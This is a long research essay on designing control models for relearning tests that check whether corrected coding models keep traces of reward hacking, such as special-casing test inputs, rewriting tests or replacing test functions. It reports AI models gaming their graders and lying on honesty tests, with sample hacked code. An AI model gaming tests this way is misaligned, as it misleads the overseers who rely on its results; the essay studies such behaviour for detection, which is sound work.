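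It matters greatly whether a control network has random weights before distillation or at the start of the relearning test. Lee and colleagues' student started from random weights, but by the time of the relearning test it had been fully distilled and could process English like the oracle. If they had tested an untrained network instead, it would have had to learn the basics of text prediction as well as Korean.

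Matching outputs does not match relearning speed because a training step acts on the weights. Let f(x) be a model's outputs on an input x. One small step of gradient descent on a relearning example x′, with learning rate η, changes those outputs by approximately

Δf(x) ≈ −η J(x) J(x′)ᵀ g(x′).

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on x with respect to the weights, and g(x′) is the derivative of the loss on x′ with respect to the outputs on x′. Two models with identical outputs have the same g, but their J can differ because it depends on the weights inside the network. The product J(x)J(x′)ᵀ determines how much training on one Korean passage, x′, changes the model's predictions on another, x. If a network still has internal features for Korean words and grammar, training on one passage can improve many predictions at once, whereas the oracle has to build those features during training.

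A corrected coding model and a control can therefore both special-case tests in 2% of problems, and even assign the same probabilities to every answer tested, while one needs much less training than the other to start hacking often. Matching their starting behaviour removes the head start from the score but doesn't answer the original question.

A relearning test on a hacking model could show a much smaller gap than Lee and colleagues found. The oracle could not read Korean, whereas any coding model can write `if n == 12: return 28` before it has been rewarded for doing so. Training on hacking mostly changes how often the model writes such a line, so correction probably leaves less behind.

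### A speech model with a forgotten language

The student that started from the reference model had learned Korean, but it had also seen more language than the oracle. To show that Korean in particular made the difference, an experimenter would need a third model that had first learned another language. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) included this kind of control in *Lost but not erased*, a study of speech recognition.

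Researchers wanted to imitate children adopted abroad, who lose their first language but may relearn its sounds unusually fast. They trained a speech recogniser with 109 million parameters on German for 8,400 updates, then switched it abruptly to French. They left out the usual decrease in the learning rate late in training so that French could keep overwriting German. After 4,000 updates of French, the model correctly predicted the next piece of a German word 25.9% of the time, compared with 25.4% when the audio was shuffled, so it was getting almost nothing from the German speech.

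The never-trained control learned only French, while the other model had also learned German and then forgotten it. After the same total number of updates, the two models reached 93.6% and 93.7% accuracy in French, too close to tell them apart by performance. Plantinga and colleagues then trained both on German and counted the steps to 70% accuracy, testing every 100 steps and interpolating between tests. The model that had forgotten German needed 14.3% fewer steps than the control (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%).

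Another control had learned English before French. The model that had forgotten German relearned it in 12.8% fewer steps than this control needed to learn it (10.9% to 14.8%). Together, the two results imply that learning English first reduced the time to learn German by only about 1.7%, since (1 − 0.143) / (1 − 0.128) is 0.983. Most of the savings therefore came from having learned German itself.

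Plantinga and colleagues also tested where in the network the German had survived. They swapped groups of layers between the model that had forgotten German and the French-only control, let the spliced models readjust, and repeated the relearning test. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the lowest four of the encoder's twelve layers, which process basic features of sound. This links the advantage to a particular part of the network, which is stronger evidence of a surviving trace than a difference in relearning speed alone.

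The savings are modest, even though the model's history is certain. Plantinga and colleagues could detect a 14% difference because they trained at least three models with different random seeds for each condition, and the runs agreed closely. With one noisy run per model, an experimenter could easily miss a saving this small or find one that isn't there.

It is unclear how far this result applies to reward hacking. The speech model forgot German because its training no longer included it, while corrective training works directly against the hack. The model also retained German mainly in sound features that it could reuse for French. Special-casing tests has no obvious counterpart to those features, although a coding model might keep a general habit of reading the test file for expected values.

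### When the retrained model recovers more

In all of the comparisons so far, the corrected model relearned faster than its control or at about the same speed. In *UNO*, by contrast, the unlearned digit generators recovered less than a retrained model, while the face generators recovered more. The paper scores this recovery as

R = |p₅₀ − p₀| / |q₅₀ − q₀|,

where p is the share of generated images that belong to the forgotten class, q is the same share for the retrained model, and the subscripts give the number of relearning updates. A score above 1 means that the unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one. (Dorna and colleagues' ratio runs the other way, with the control's gain on top.)

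The scores ranged from 0 to 0.315 on handwritten digits, where the forgotten class was the digit 1, and from 1.329 to 1.529 on celebrity faces, where the forgotten class was male faces. The method the paper is named after scored 0.270 on digits and 1.357 on faces, so the difference does not come from using a different unlearning method on each dataset.

A model can't retain less of the digit 1 than a model that never saw it, so complete removal, with nothing else changed, should give a score near 1. *UNO* interprets the low scores on digits as a sign of successful unlearning, but a score of 0.27 means that unlearning also made the digit harder to learn, either by training against it or by damaging the model.

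Damage probably explains the most extreme score. Gradient ascent, which unlearns by increasing the model's error on the forgotten class, scored exactly 0. Its images after unlearning were unrecognisable, with a Fréchet Inception Distance (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones) of 612, compared with about 21 for the original model. A generator that can no longer draw digits is unlikely to relearn one in 50 updates. Damage is a less convincing explanation for the other methods' scores, since four of them kept image quality close to the original and still scored between 0.26 and 0.29.

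The scores for faces are uncertain because each comes from one relearning run and 128 generated images. If the true share of male faces were 20%, sampling alone would give a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. All four methods tested on faces scored above 1, but all four scores have the same retrained model in the denominator. If that model recovered unusually little in its one run, all four scores would be too high. Repeating the retrained model's run would improve every comparison, and is probably a better use of computing power than testing a fifth method.

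A coding model can score above or below 1 for the same reasons. If the corrected model relearns special-casing more slowly than a sibling learns it, correction added some resistance or some damage. This does not show that the original hack is gone, because the added resistance may be hiding it.

### When no clean model exists

The retrained model is the most common control in this research because the networks are small enough to train twice. *UNO* had no such control for its largest generator, which has 675 million parameters and was originally trained for 7 million steps. The paper reports that one unlearning method seemed particularly resistant to relearning on that network. Without a retrained model, readers cannot tell whether a generator that had never seen the forgotten class would have resisted just as well.

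A company may give outside researchers a finished model, and sometimes the pretrained version, but seldom the checkpoint from just before a particular unwanted behaviour appeared. Lee and colleagues had a similar problem when they moved from their own small models to Gemma-2-2B, a public model from Google, to test unlearning of knowledge relevant to weapons. They no longer had an oracle, so they compared their method with other unlearning methods. This comparison ranks the methods, but even the model that relearns most slowly might still relearn faster than a model without the knowledge would learn it.

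If the only earlier checkpoint is the pretrained one, using it as the parent means the comparison includes the effects of all later training, including the training that taught the model to follow instructions. A researcher can avoid this by taking a public model as the parent, teaching it to special-case tests, and then correcting it. The researcher then has the parent and can train any siblings from it. However, the result applies to a hack learned in a short experiment, which correction may remove more easily than one that developed during long reinforcement learning.

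Distillation may be a substitute when retraining is impractical because nobody can identify all of the offending data. Lee and colleagues took models that had undergone ordinary unlearning and distilled them into randomly initialised networks. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the oracle. A researcher could distil a corrected coding model in the same way and use the student as a control that behaves like the corrected model but has none of its weights.

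This substitute takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues gave each student as many updates as the original pretraining, though a variant that starts from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model came close to the oracle with 60 to 80% of the computation of retraining. The student also learns any unwanted behaviour the teacher still shows. In one arithmetic experiment, the unlearned teacher still solved 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget, and its student resisted relearning less well than the others. A corrected model that still special-cases 2% of tests would pass some of that on, so its student would not strictly be a never-trained control.

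The parent checkpoint may already know the target behaviour, and no amount of computing power after pretraining can fix that. Plantinga and colleagues could be sure that their French-only model had never heard German because they chose all of its training data. Researchers have no such guarantee for a coding model's parent, and Epifano's base model already showed some reward hacking before any training on that behaviour. Such a parent is never-trained only in the sense that nobody rewarded it for hacking between pretraining and the test.

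If the corrected model and its parent both pass 50% special-casing after 40 steps, the result is zero savings, and correction may have undone what the reinforcement learning added. But both models could still have a well-developed ability to cheat and return to it quickly. The experimenter should therefore report how often the parent special-cases tests, and what probability it assigns to special-cased solutions, before any relearning begins. If these are already high, the comparison can only detect what later training added to the parent's existing habit.

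## Controls trained on related but harmless data

While learning to special-case tests, the coding model also became familiar with the task format, the tools and the style of answer the grader accepts. This familiarity alone could speed relearning. A sibling trained without the episodes that rewarded hacking misses this practice too. If it is slow to learn special-casing, the experimenter can't tell whether that is because it has no trace of the hack or only because it lacks practice.

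A *harmless-training control* starts from the same parent checkpoint as the corrected model and trains on similar tasks, in the same format and for about as long, but nothing in its training rewards or demonstrates the special-casing hack. It then goes through a sham correction. If the corrected model relearns the hack faster than the control learns it, familiarity with the environment can't explain the difference, to the extent that the two kinds of training match.

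### Honest solutions to the same prompts

If the coding model learned to hack from written demonstrations, the experimenter can make the control data by keeping every prompt and replacing each hacked answer with a working solution. For the divisor problem, the hacking model trains on code that hardcodes the return values for 12 and 7, while the control trains on a loop that adds up the divisors of n. Both models train on the same problems in the same order, with the same batch size and learning rate.

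The prompts should match word for word, because a hack can depend on a single sentence. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the code that checked the solution. In one experiment, the researchers added a sentence to the training prompts saying that the test would "pass perfectly". Two Qwen models exploited the loophole almost every time during training, but almost never after the researchers removed the sentence. A control trained without such a sentence would be unfamiliar with the cue that triggers the hack.

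The honest solutions also need checking. *Countdown-Code* reports that models fine-tuned on another model's answers can learn reward hacking when as little as 1% of those answers contain it. In a set of 10,000 supposedly honest solutions, 1% would be 100 special-cased solutions, and a control trained on that set would no longer be a never-trained control.

Sometimes no prompt has both a hacked and an honest answer, since a model tends to cheat on the problems it can't solve. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, had this problem with one of its datasets, so it matched 286 clean runs to hacking runs by task and model where possible, then by task family, and finally used any run that reviewers had labelled normal. An experimenter could build a control set in the same order, but each step makes the match looser, and the honest solutions may come mostly from easy problems.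 A stronger model could write solutions to the hard ones, though the control model would then also learn the stronger model's style.

### The same environment with the loophole closed

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so the experimenter has to change what earns a reward. For special-casing, the experimenter could grade each solution on hidden inputs as well as the visible ones. Code that returns the right answer only for the visible inputs n = 12 and n = 7 would then fail on the hidden input n = 30.

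*Steering RL Training* (2025) used this kind of control for a different hack. The model, Qwen3-4B, solved programming problems in an environment where its code could replace the function that ran the tests. After 200 steps with the loophole open, it hacked in about 79% of evaluation problems. After the same training with the loophole closed, the rate was about 0%, as it had been before training. Each condition had three runs.

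The closed version also did not mention the test function, which every prompt in the open version named. That difference matters little for showing that the loophole caused the hacking. For a relearning test, it would be better to keep the sentence naming the function and close the loophole, so that both models see the same wording in training.

Some environments need corrected tests as well as patched loopholes. *Shallow Beliefs*, for example, built its training environment from 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. If the tests in such an environment stay incorrect, correct solutions still fail, and the control model has no honest way to earn the reward.

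Closing a loophole usually lowers the reward as well. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing every test earned another 3. When the loophole was open, the models could rewrite the tests. The researchers then tested every model for hacking with the loophole open and for honest performance with it closed.

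| Model | Loophole during training | Hack rate | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Open | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Closed | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Open | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Closed | 1.9% | 6.8% |

By the end of training, Phi-4-mini would have been receiving a reward close to the maximum of 3.5 per answer with the loophole open. With the loophole closed, a solve rate of 15.2% gives about 0.5 + 3 × 0.152 = 0.96, even if all the code compiles.

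The models also differ in honest coding ability, which could affect how fast each one takes up hacking. Wu and Tang saw both models first try to rewrite the tests, usually without success, then turn to honest solutions, and return to rewriting the tests after about 25 steps. They suspected this was because honest solutions earned too little reward. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Llama still returned to hacking, but Phi-4-mini kept solving the problems honestly. When they limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner.

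If an experimenter uses the closed-loophole Phi-4-mini as a control and retrains both models with reinforcement learning, the control may be slow to hack because its honest solutions already earn rewards. The other model's faster return to hacking would then look like evidence that it remembered the hack. Training both models on demonstrations of hacking instead, or using problems that neither can solve honestly, would avoid this.

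### Ordinary coding practice in character-trained models

*It's Just a Small Weapon* includes an ordinary-coding arm that resembles a harmless-training control. The researchers had first trained versions of gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution with a rule against gaming evaluations. One version, called assigned rules, learned to follow the rules because the constitution sets them, while another, called value-grounded rules, learned to justify them by American interests.

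Each version then received 50 steps of reinforcement learning on hackable coding tasks. A separate copy of each received 50 steps on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, with the test files restored before grading so that editing them could not help. The table shows how often each model then hacked on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, the simpler *ImpossibleBench* problem set.

| Model | After ordinary coding | After reward-hacking training |
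|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 0.5% | 52% |
| Value-grounded rules | 6.4% | 13% |

For the assigned-rules model, 50 steps of coding practice clearly did not produce the hacking, but the result for the value-grounded model is less clear. *It's Just a Small Weapon* tested each model once on 204 problems, so 0.5% is one hack and 6.4% is 13 hacks. The ordinary-coding arm also had only one training run per model, so the difference between 6.4% and 13% could partly reflect variation between runs.

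The two arms match in number of steps but not in tasks. The hackable environments included competition problems and rewriting a library's code without using the library, while the ordinary arm had only bug fixing. Ordinary coding also did some harm. It raised the assigned-rules model's hack rate from 23% to 30% on a set of mostly non-coding tasks, and it raised both models' rate of lying on an honesty test from about 18%, to 25% in one and 23% in the other. Experimenters should therefore measure what a supposedly harmless control has learned before using it.

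This arm tested whether a kind of training produces hacking in the first place. Nobody corrected the hacking models and then trained them to hack again. A hacking rate of 0.5% after ordinary coding training does not show how many steps that model would need to reach 50% if someone started rewarding hacks. A relearning test would correct the hacking models, give the ordinary-coding models the same corrective training, and then train all of them to hack.

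The same researchers used a more closely matched control when they tested whether continued training on the constitution would reduce hacking. They added 125 short requests to every step of reward-hacking training, which accounted for about a quarter of the tokens the model produced. The requests were questions about the constitution in one arm and ordinary chat in the other. On the mostly non-coding tasks, the two models hacked at rates of 26% and 24% with constitution questions, and both hacked at 37% with chat. Both arms had extra training, so extra training alone can't explain the difference.

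### Matches that conflict

Ideally, the control would have the same prompts, updates, tokens and reward as the hacking model, but usually no control can match all four.

Matching prompts and updates can leave the control with more training tokens than the hacking model, because a hack is often shorter than a real solution. Suppose hacked solutions average 60 tokens and honest ones 180. With 3,000 examples each, the hacking model trains on 180,000 tokens of answers and the control on 540,000. Cutting the control to 1,000 examples equalises the tokens, but the control then sees a third of the problems and gets a third of the updates. Since the control is meant to provide familiarity with the tasks, it usually makes sense to match prompts and updates first and report the difference in tokens.

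Reward is harder to match between a hacking model and its control. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) classifies a model as hacking only if it gets a higher reward than a model trained on the same task without loopholes. Under that definition, a control trained without loopholes always has the lower reward.

Paying the control more for each honest solution may not help. Wu and Tang used Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method that samples several answers to each problem and gives each one an advantage of

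A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Multiplying every reward by four also multiplies μ and σ by four, so A stays the same. The control's total reward would match on paper, but its training would not have changed.

The formula also shows that equal numbers of updates need not produce equal amounts of learning. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Wu and Tang sampled 16 answers per problem, and Llama's honest solve rate after training was 0.068. If each answer passes with that probability, the chance that all 16 fail is (1 − 0.068)¹⁶, or about 32%. The real share of groups with no passing answer is probably higher, because successes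 tend to fall on the easier problems. Late in Phi-4-mini's hacking run, nearly every answer passed, so it also learned almost nothing from most groups.

Easier problems would raise the control's reward in a way that affects its training, but its tasks would no longer match the hacking model's. Stopping the hacking run early would lower the hacking model's reward, but would leave less of a hack to correct. The experimenter could also copy each of the hacking model's rewards to the control. The totals would then be identical, but the control's rewards would not depend on its answers.

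### Yoked copies and the effect of reward history

In a classic experiment on learned helplessness, pairs of dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them by pressing a panel. Animal researchers call this a *yoked* design. Most of the dogs without control later failed to learn to escape shocks even when they could. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) used the same design to test whether control over rewards changes how fast a language model learns afterwards.

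He made eight pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, all from one checkpoint. In each game, a copy chose A or B twice, giving four possible sequences. For one copy in each pair, "B, then A" earned a reward 90% of the time and every other sequence earned one 10% of the time. The other copy, the yoked control, received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies received a small penalty for choosing B first. This phase lasted 64 updates of eight games each.

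Schulz then kept only the weights, reset the optimiser and trained every copy on a new game with different answer tokens. He used each of the four sequences as the target in separate runs. He measured each copy's expected reward, minus the cost, after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 updates. A copy's gain was the average of these six values minus its value before the first update, so a higher starting value did not count as learning.

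The copies with control gained 4.02 points more than their yoked twins (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16), and they gained more in all eight pairs. After 16 updates, both groups performed equally well, close to the maximum. Control sped up learning, but an experimenter who looked only at update 16 would have missed the effect.

The copies with control learned "B, then A" faster than their twins, which practice at that sequence could explain. They also learned "A, then A" and "B, then B" faster, although the first game had never favoured either. On these two targets, they started 2.4 and 0.9 percentage points behind their twins, respectively, in the probability of the correct sequence. After four updates they were 9.7 and 12.2 points ahead. Reward history can therefore speed up the learning of sequences that training never singled out for reward.

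The advantage came mostly from the benefit of having control rather than from harm caused by lacking it. Schulz compared both groups with baseline copies that had learned from no rewards in the first phase. The copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the baseline copies. The yoked copies, which lacked control, gained 0.56 points more than the baseline copies, with an interval that included zero.

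The copies with control had also practised different answers from their twins, answering "B, then A" in 4,039 of 4,096 games compared with 634. When Schulz trained further copies on the same answers without the individual rewards, they gained 3.35 points over the copies with no reward learning, which is most of the 3.81. In a second experiment, he therefore trained both copies in each pair on identical prewritten answers and gave them the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. Across 16 pairs, that copy gained 8.67 points more on a new three-step task (7.71 to 9.45), so the link between answer and reward had its own effect.

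During the original training, the coding model's rewards closely followed its hacks. A yoked control would receive equally large rewards that bore no steady relation to its answers, which might make it slower to learn any new behaviour. In a relearning test, the corrected model would then show savings relative to this control even if correction had removed every trace of special-casing. Training both models on a control behaviour that neither has learned could reveal the problem, because the yoked control would be slower to learn that too.

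An ordinary closed-loophole control avoids the worst of this problem because its rewards still depend on its answers. But its rewards are rarer, and its answers probably shift less steadily in one direction. Schulz did not test whether either difference matters.

As with Lee and colleagues' distilled students, comparing the models' answers before relearning would not be enough to predict how readily they relearn. Schulz simulated the new training from each copy's starting answers and its Jacobian, the matrix J in the earlier formula for a training step. When he gave both copies the same Jacobian, the predicted advantage almost disappeared. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a similar warning about hacking models. The same reinforcement learning, run from two checkpoints with different fine-tuning mixtures, raised hacking from 56% to 98% of answers in one case and from 61% to over 99%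 in the other. The paper does not attribute differences between the runs to the starting rates, because changing the mixture had also changed how the models respond to gradients.

The size of the effect in a real coding model is unknown. Schulz used small models and trained only part of their last four layers, on a game whose rewarded answer they already knew. The overall advantage was still 3.02 points with eight other starting checkpoints and 3.90 points in a model about three times as large. But with those eight checkpoints, the advantage on the reversed sequence, "A, then B", was only 0.61 points and could have been zero.

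### How close the harmless data should be

Epifano compared three kinds of harmless data when repairing the model that had learned from bad medical advice: corrected answers to the same prompts, correct answers to other medical prompts, and ordinary chat. An experimenter could also choose controls at these three levels of similarity to the harmful data. For the coding model, the controls would be honest solutions to the problems it hacked, honest solutions to other programming problems, and chat.

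If the control's data are too different from the corrected model's, the control doesn't account for familiarity with the environment. For example, a control trained to answer questions about Python in prose learns about the language but never reads a test file or submits code for grading. If it takes 80 steps to exceed a 50% special-casing rate and the corrected model takes 40, the apparent savings of 50% include any speedup from what the corrected model learned about the environment. If structure matters more than topic, as it did in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, a control that writes spreadsheet formulas for the same kind of grader might be better than one that discusses Python.

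Control data that are too similar to the hack may teach part of it. Suppose the control's solution to the divisor problem starts with `known = {7: 8, 12: 28}`, returns the stored value if n is in the table, and otherwise calculates the sum. This solution is legitimate because it works for every n. But it gives the model practice in copying expected answers from the tests, and deleting the calculation would turn it into a hack. A control trained on thousands of these solutions might pass 50% after 42 steps. Savings would then be only 5%, and a real trace could go unnoticed.

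Training data may still encourage hacking after the hacked answers are removed. One method in *Steering RL Training* left the loophole open but used a perfect detector to exclude every hacked answer from the updates. The hack rate still rose to 0.9%, compared with about 0% when the loophole was closed. Correct solutions that also replaced the test function stayed in the training data, and attempts to replace it became more common.

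In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues found that training on correctly labelled outcomes still made a model more likely to hack. They used context distillation, in which a model writes answers under one prompt and then trains on them under another. In their data, the model mentioned a test case in 50% of the reasoning traces and stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%. An experimenter building a control should therefore read the reasoning as well as the final code, and avoid honest solutions that a hacking model wrote.

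A different exploit, such as exiting the program before the tests run, can also be too close to special-casing to use for training the control. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that GPT-OSS models trained on some exploits also became more likely to use exploits held out of training. Qwen models did so only when the prompt asked them to hack. Whether training a model to exit early would teach it to special-case may therefore depend on the model.

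An experimenter with enough computing power can use several controls, some trained on data closer to the corrected model's than others. In the running example, the control that stores test answers takes 42 steps, a control trained with the loophole closed takes 50, and the one that discusses Python takes 80. The corrected model takes 40, a saving of 5%, 20% and 50% respectively. The closed-loophole control gives the best single estimate because it was trained in the same environment without copying answers from the tests. If the control that stores test answers had also needed 80 steps, neither familiarity nor practice at copying those answers could easily explain why the corrected model needed only 40.

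## Matching what corrective training changed

Correction changes more than the behaviour it targets, and some of the changes affect how fast the model learns anything afterwards. It can damage general ability, so that the model struggles to write working code of any kind. It can reduce the model's capacity to learn, even if its code is as good as before. It can also make the hack so improbable that relearning must first undo this suppression. Ordinary tests usually reveal damaged ability, but lost capacity to learn and deep suppression are harder to detect. Either of these two can make a model that kept much of the hack relearn it no faster than a model that never had it.

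### Suppression that relearning has to undo

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied suppression in an artificial grammar, where they knew exactly what the model had to learn. The grammar builds 16-token sequences in four levels. One symbol at the top expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and so on down to level 1, whose rules produce the visible tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol could expand in six ways. Luo and colleagues trained a 12.6-million-parameter network on this grammar for a million steps, then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the remaining three.

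At first, about half of the rules in the model's output were deleted ones. This share fell to nearly zero early in fine-tuning, but the model could still interpret deleted rules in its input. Luo and colleagues checked this with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity. The probe still identified the symbol behind a deleted rule almost perfectly, and its accuracy fell only after orders of magnitude more steps than the model took to stop producing such rules. The timing of this drop depended on the learning rate.

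The relearning test used checkpoints from throughout the fine-tuning. Each was trained on the original grammar with a reset optimiser. The measure was the number of steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules at a given level, close to the 50% in the grammar itself. The reference was a network with the same architecture, trained from random weights.

| Rule level | Checkpoints after suppression, with the internal representations intact | Latest checkpoint, with the representations lost |
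|---|---|---|
| 4 (top) | Faster than a new network | Faster than a new network |
| 2 and 3 | Faster than a new network | Slower than a new network |
| 1 (visible tokens) | Slower than a new network | Slower than a new network |

The level 1 results show that relearning can be slow even when the rules have not been removed. At the earlier checkpoints, the probe showed that the model still represented the deleted level 1 rules correctly, yet it took longer to start using them again than a new network took to learn them. Luo and colleagues explain that a new network learns these rules within very few steps, while the fine-tuned network first has to reverse the suppression. At every level, relearning took longer the later it started. This slowing began while the probe was still near perfect and fine-tuning was making the deleted rules less and less probable.

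The relearning times come from a single random seed, so the exact size of each gap is uncertain. But one clear case is enough to show that slow relearning does not prove that training removed a behavior. Special-casing is probably more like a level 1 rule than a level 4 rule, because any coding model can learn it quickly. A surviving trace of it could then save only a few relearning steps, and undoing the suppression could easily take more steps than that.

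A network with random weights is also a mismatched reference, since it was never trained to avoid the deleted rules. A network trained from the start on only the three kept rules would be a closer match, because it would have learned to give the deleted rules a very low probability without ever having learned them.

Luo and colleagues used a control of this kind in a second experiment. They trained a model with 34 million parameters on mixed English and French text, fine-tuned it on English alone, and then trained it on the mixture again. One of the comparison models had only ever learned English. After 100 steps of English-only fine-tuning, the bilingual model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much training as the English-only model. Since both models had learned to produce only English, suppression is a less likely explanation for the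 slow return than it was in the grammar experiment. By then, the bilingual model's internal representations also distinguished French sentences from shuffled French words less well than before, which is separate evidence of loss.

### How suppression can cancel a trace

A simplified calculation shows how a real trace can disappear from the results. Let p be the probability that a model special-cases a test, and let z = ln(p / (1 − p)) be its log-odds. Suppose each step of training on hacking demonstrations raises z by k(1 − p), where k is the model's learning speed. Starting from log-odds z₀, the model reaches p = 50% after about

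T = (1 − z₀ − exp(z₀)) / k

steps.

Suppose a never-trained control skipped correction, special-cases one test in 1,000 and has k = 0.1. Its starting log-odds are −6.9, so it needs about 79 steps. The corrected model kept a trace of the hack that makes it learn 50% faster (k = 0.15), but correction cut its special-casing rate to one test in 100,000. Its starting log-odds are therefore −11.5, and it needs about 83 steps. The experimenter would see slightly negative savings and might conclude that nothing of the hack had survived.

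Sampling might not reveal this difference in starting rates, and the difference would probably matter more under reinforcement learning. The step counts are only illustrative, because a real model has far more than one number to adjust.

### Loss of the ability to learn

A network can become slower to learn new things after long training, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, define it as a decline in how much a model improves on new data under a fixed training budget. It differs from forgetting, which is the loss of what the model already knew.

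They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting word embeddings), on eight languages in turn, and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, measured how quickly the copy's error fell, and then discarded it. Every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese less efficiently. The decline started after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. Three smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed together throughout, so the decline did not require abrupt changes of task.

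A developer's corrective training is much shorter than the training in this experiment, where each cycle contained 40 billion tokens and the effect was still small enough that differences between the training languages often obscured it. The experiment is more useful as a guide to measurement. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also tracked the size of the weights, the share of nearly inactive units and the behaviour of the attention heads, and none of these consistently followed the decline in learning. To check reliably that a corrected model learns normally, an experimenter therefore has to train a copy on something new, because inspecting the weights isn't enough.

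Repeating a narrow set of examples can cause a larger loss much sooner. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 epochs, then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning. They also made a third version by averaging the 32-epoch model's weights with the base model's and resetting a few units to their original values. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

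| Fine-tuning | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 epochs | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 epochs, then moved back towards the base model | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The 32-epoch model started slightly ahead but finished behind. Its answers had become very predictable, with an average entropy (a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) of 0.024, compared with 0.184 after 2 epochs. When a model nearly always gives the same answer, reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reward.

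Training for 32 epochs is extreme, and Liu and colleagues measured mathematics rather than misbehaviour. But a developer with only a few hundred honest solutions might repeat them many times during correction. If the corrected model then relearned special-casing slowly, the reason might be that it had become slow to learn any new way of answering.

### Sham correction

A *sham correction* is the corrective training applied to a model that never learned the target behaviour. For the coding model, the control trains on the same honest solutions in the same order, with the same optimiser settings and number of steps. If repeated training makes a model harder to change, or training on honest code makes any model slower to learn to hack, the control should show the same effect.

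In the calculation above, suppose a sham correction also reduces the control's special-casing rate to one in 100,000. The control now needs 125 steps instead of 79, while the corrected model still needs 83, so savings are 34% and the trace is visible again. Testing the control both with and without the sham correction also shows how much the corrective training slows a model that had nothing to correct, which here is 46 steps.

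Epifano's repair experiment shows that giving the control the same amount of ordinary training isn't equivalent to matching what corrective training changed. The models trained on bad medical advice, which initially gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time, received 107 more steps of training on one of three sets of 1,712 examples.

| Further training | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Corrected answers to the original medical prompts | 2.4% |
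| Correct answers to other medical prompts | 2.5% |
| Generic chat | 14.9% |

Averaged over three seeds, generic chat lowered the rate by 13.6 percentage points, although its data did not address the bad advice. Corrections lowered the rate by 12.5 points more than generic chat did (95% interval 5.8 to 19.2), so generic chat achieved about half the reduction that corrections did. The three sets had equal numbers of examples and steps and roughly equal numbers of answer tokens, although the chat prompts were much longer.

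Continued training is therefore not a neutral control. An experimenter who wants a comparison model that still contains the hack might continue training the hacking model on generic data for as long as correction lasts, but that model could lose much of its hacking. Training on generic chat also raised the judged quality of medical answers by 38 points and left the models with more apparent refusals (139 to 151 out of 1,120 answers, compared with 71 to 80 after corrections). A control that refuses more often might take longer to start hacking for that reason alone.

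The sham correction should therefore use the real corrective data where possible. If the control never saw the problems on which the other model hacked, honest solutions to different problems may be an acceptable substitute, since Epifano found that correct answers to other medical prompts worked about as well as corrections of the original ones. However, that comparison was based on how often the models gave misaligned answers, and two datasets could affect that rate equally but produce models that relearn at different speeds.

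### When the correction has nothing to correct

A sham correction can use the same training settings as the real one and still barely change the control. If the control already writes honest solutions, it has little to learn from more of them. Epifano's training records suggest how much the amount left to learn can differ between datasets. The poisoned models' loss on generic chat fell from 0.63 to 0.57, while their loss on medical corrections fell from 1.49 to 1.18. He infers that the models could already predict the chat but were wrong about the medicine.

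Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. If the developer corrects the coding model by penalising special-cased answers, a control that never special-cases won't be penalised, though it may still learn from rewards for honest solutions. The experimenter could then report the same number of corrective steps for both models, even though only one had learned to avoid special-casing.

One remedy is to match the result of correction instead of the number of steps. The experimenter measures the probability that the corrected model assigns to a fixed set of special-cased solutions, then continues the sham correction until the control assigns them the same probability. This could take many more steps, which would give the control extra coding practice and perhaps make it more rigid. If so, it is worth testing two controls, one matched on steps and the other on probability.

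The experimenter can also save the hacked answers that the coding model wrote during its correction and penalise the control for the same answers. But this exposes the control to thousands of examples of special-casing, and it might learn something about their form even though it is penalised for them. The experimenter should check whether the control has become better at telling a working hack from a broken one before treating it as never-trained.

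A third option is to teach the control a different unwanted behaviour and correct it with the same method. For example, the control could learn to claim in its comments that it had measured the code's speed when it had not. The penalty then has a behaviour to suppress, and both models have learned an unwanted behaviour and lost it. The control's behaviour must be different enough from special-casing that learning it doesn't also teach special-casing. Another way of cheating the tests would be a risky choice, because EleutherAI found that some models trained on one set of exploits became more likely to use others.

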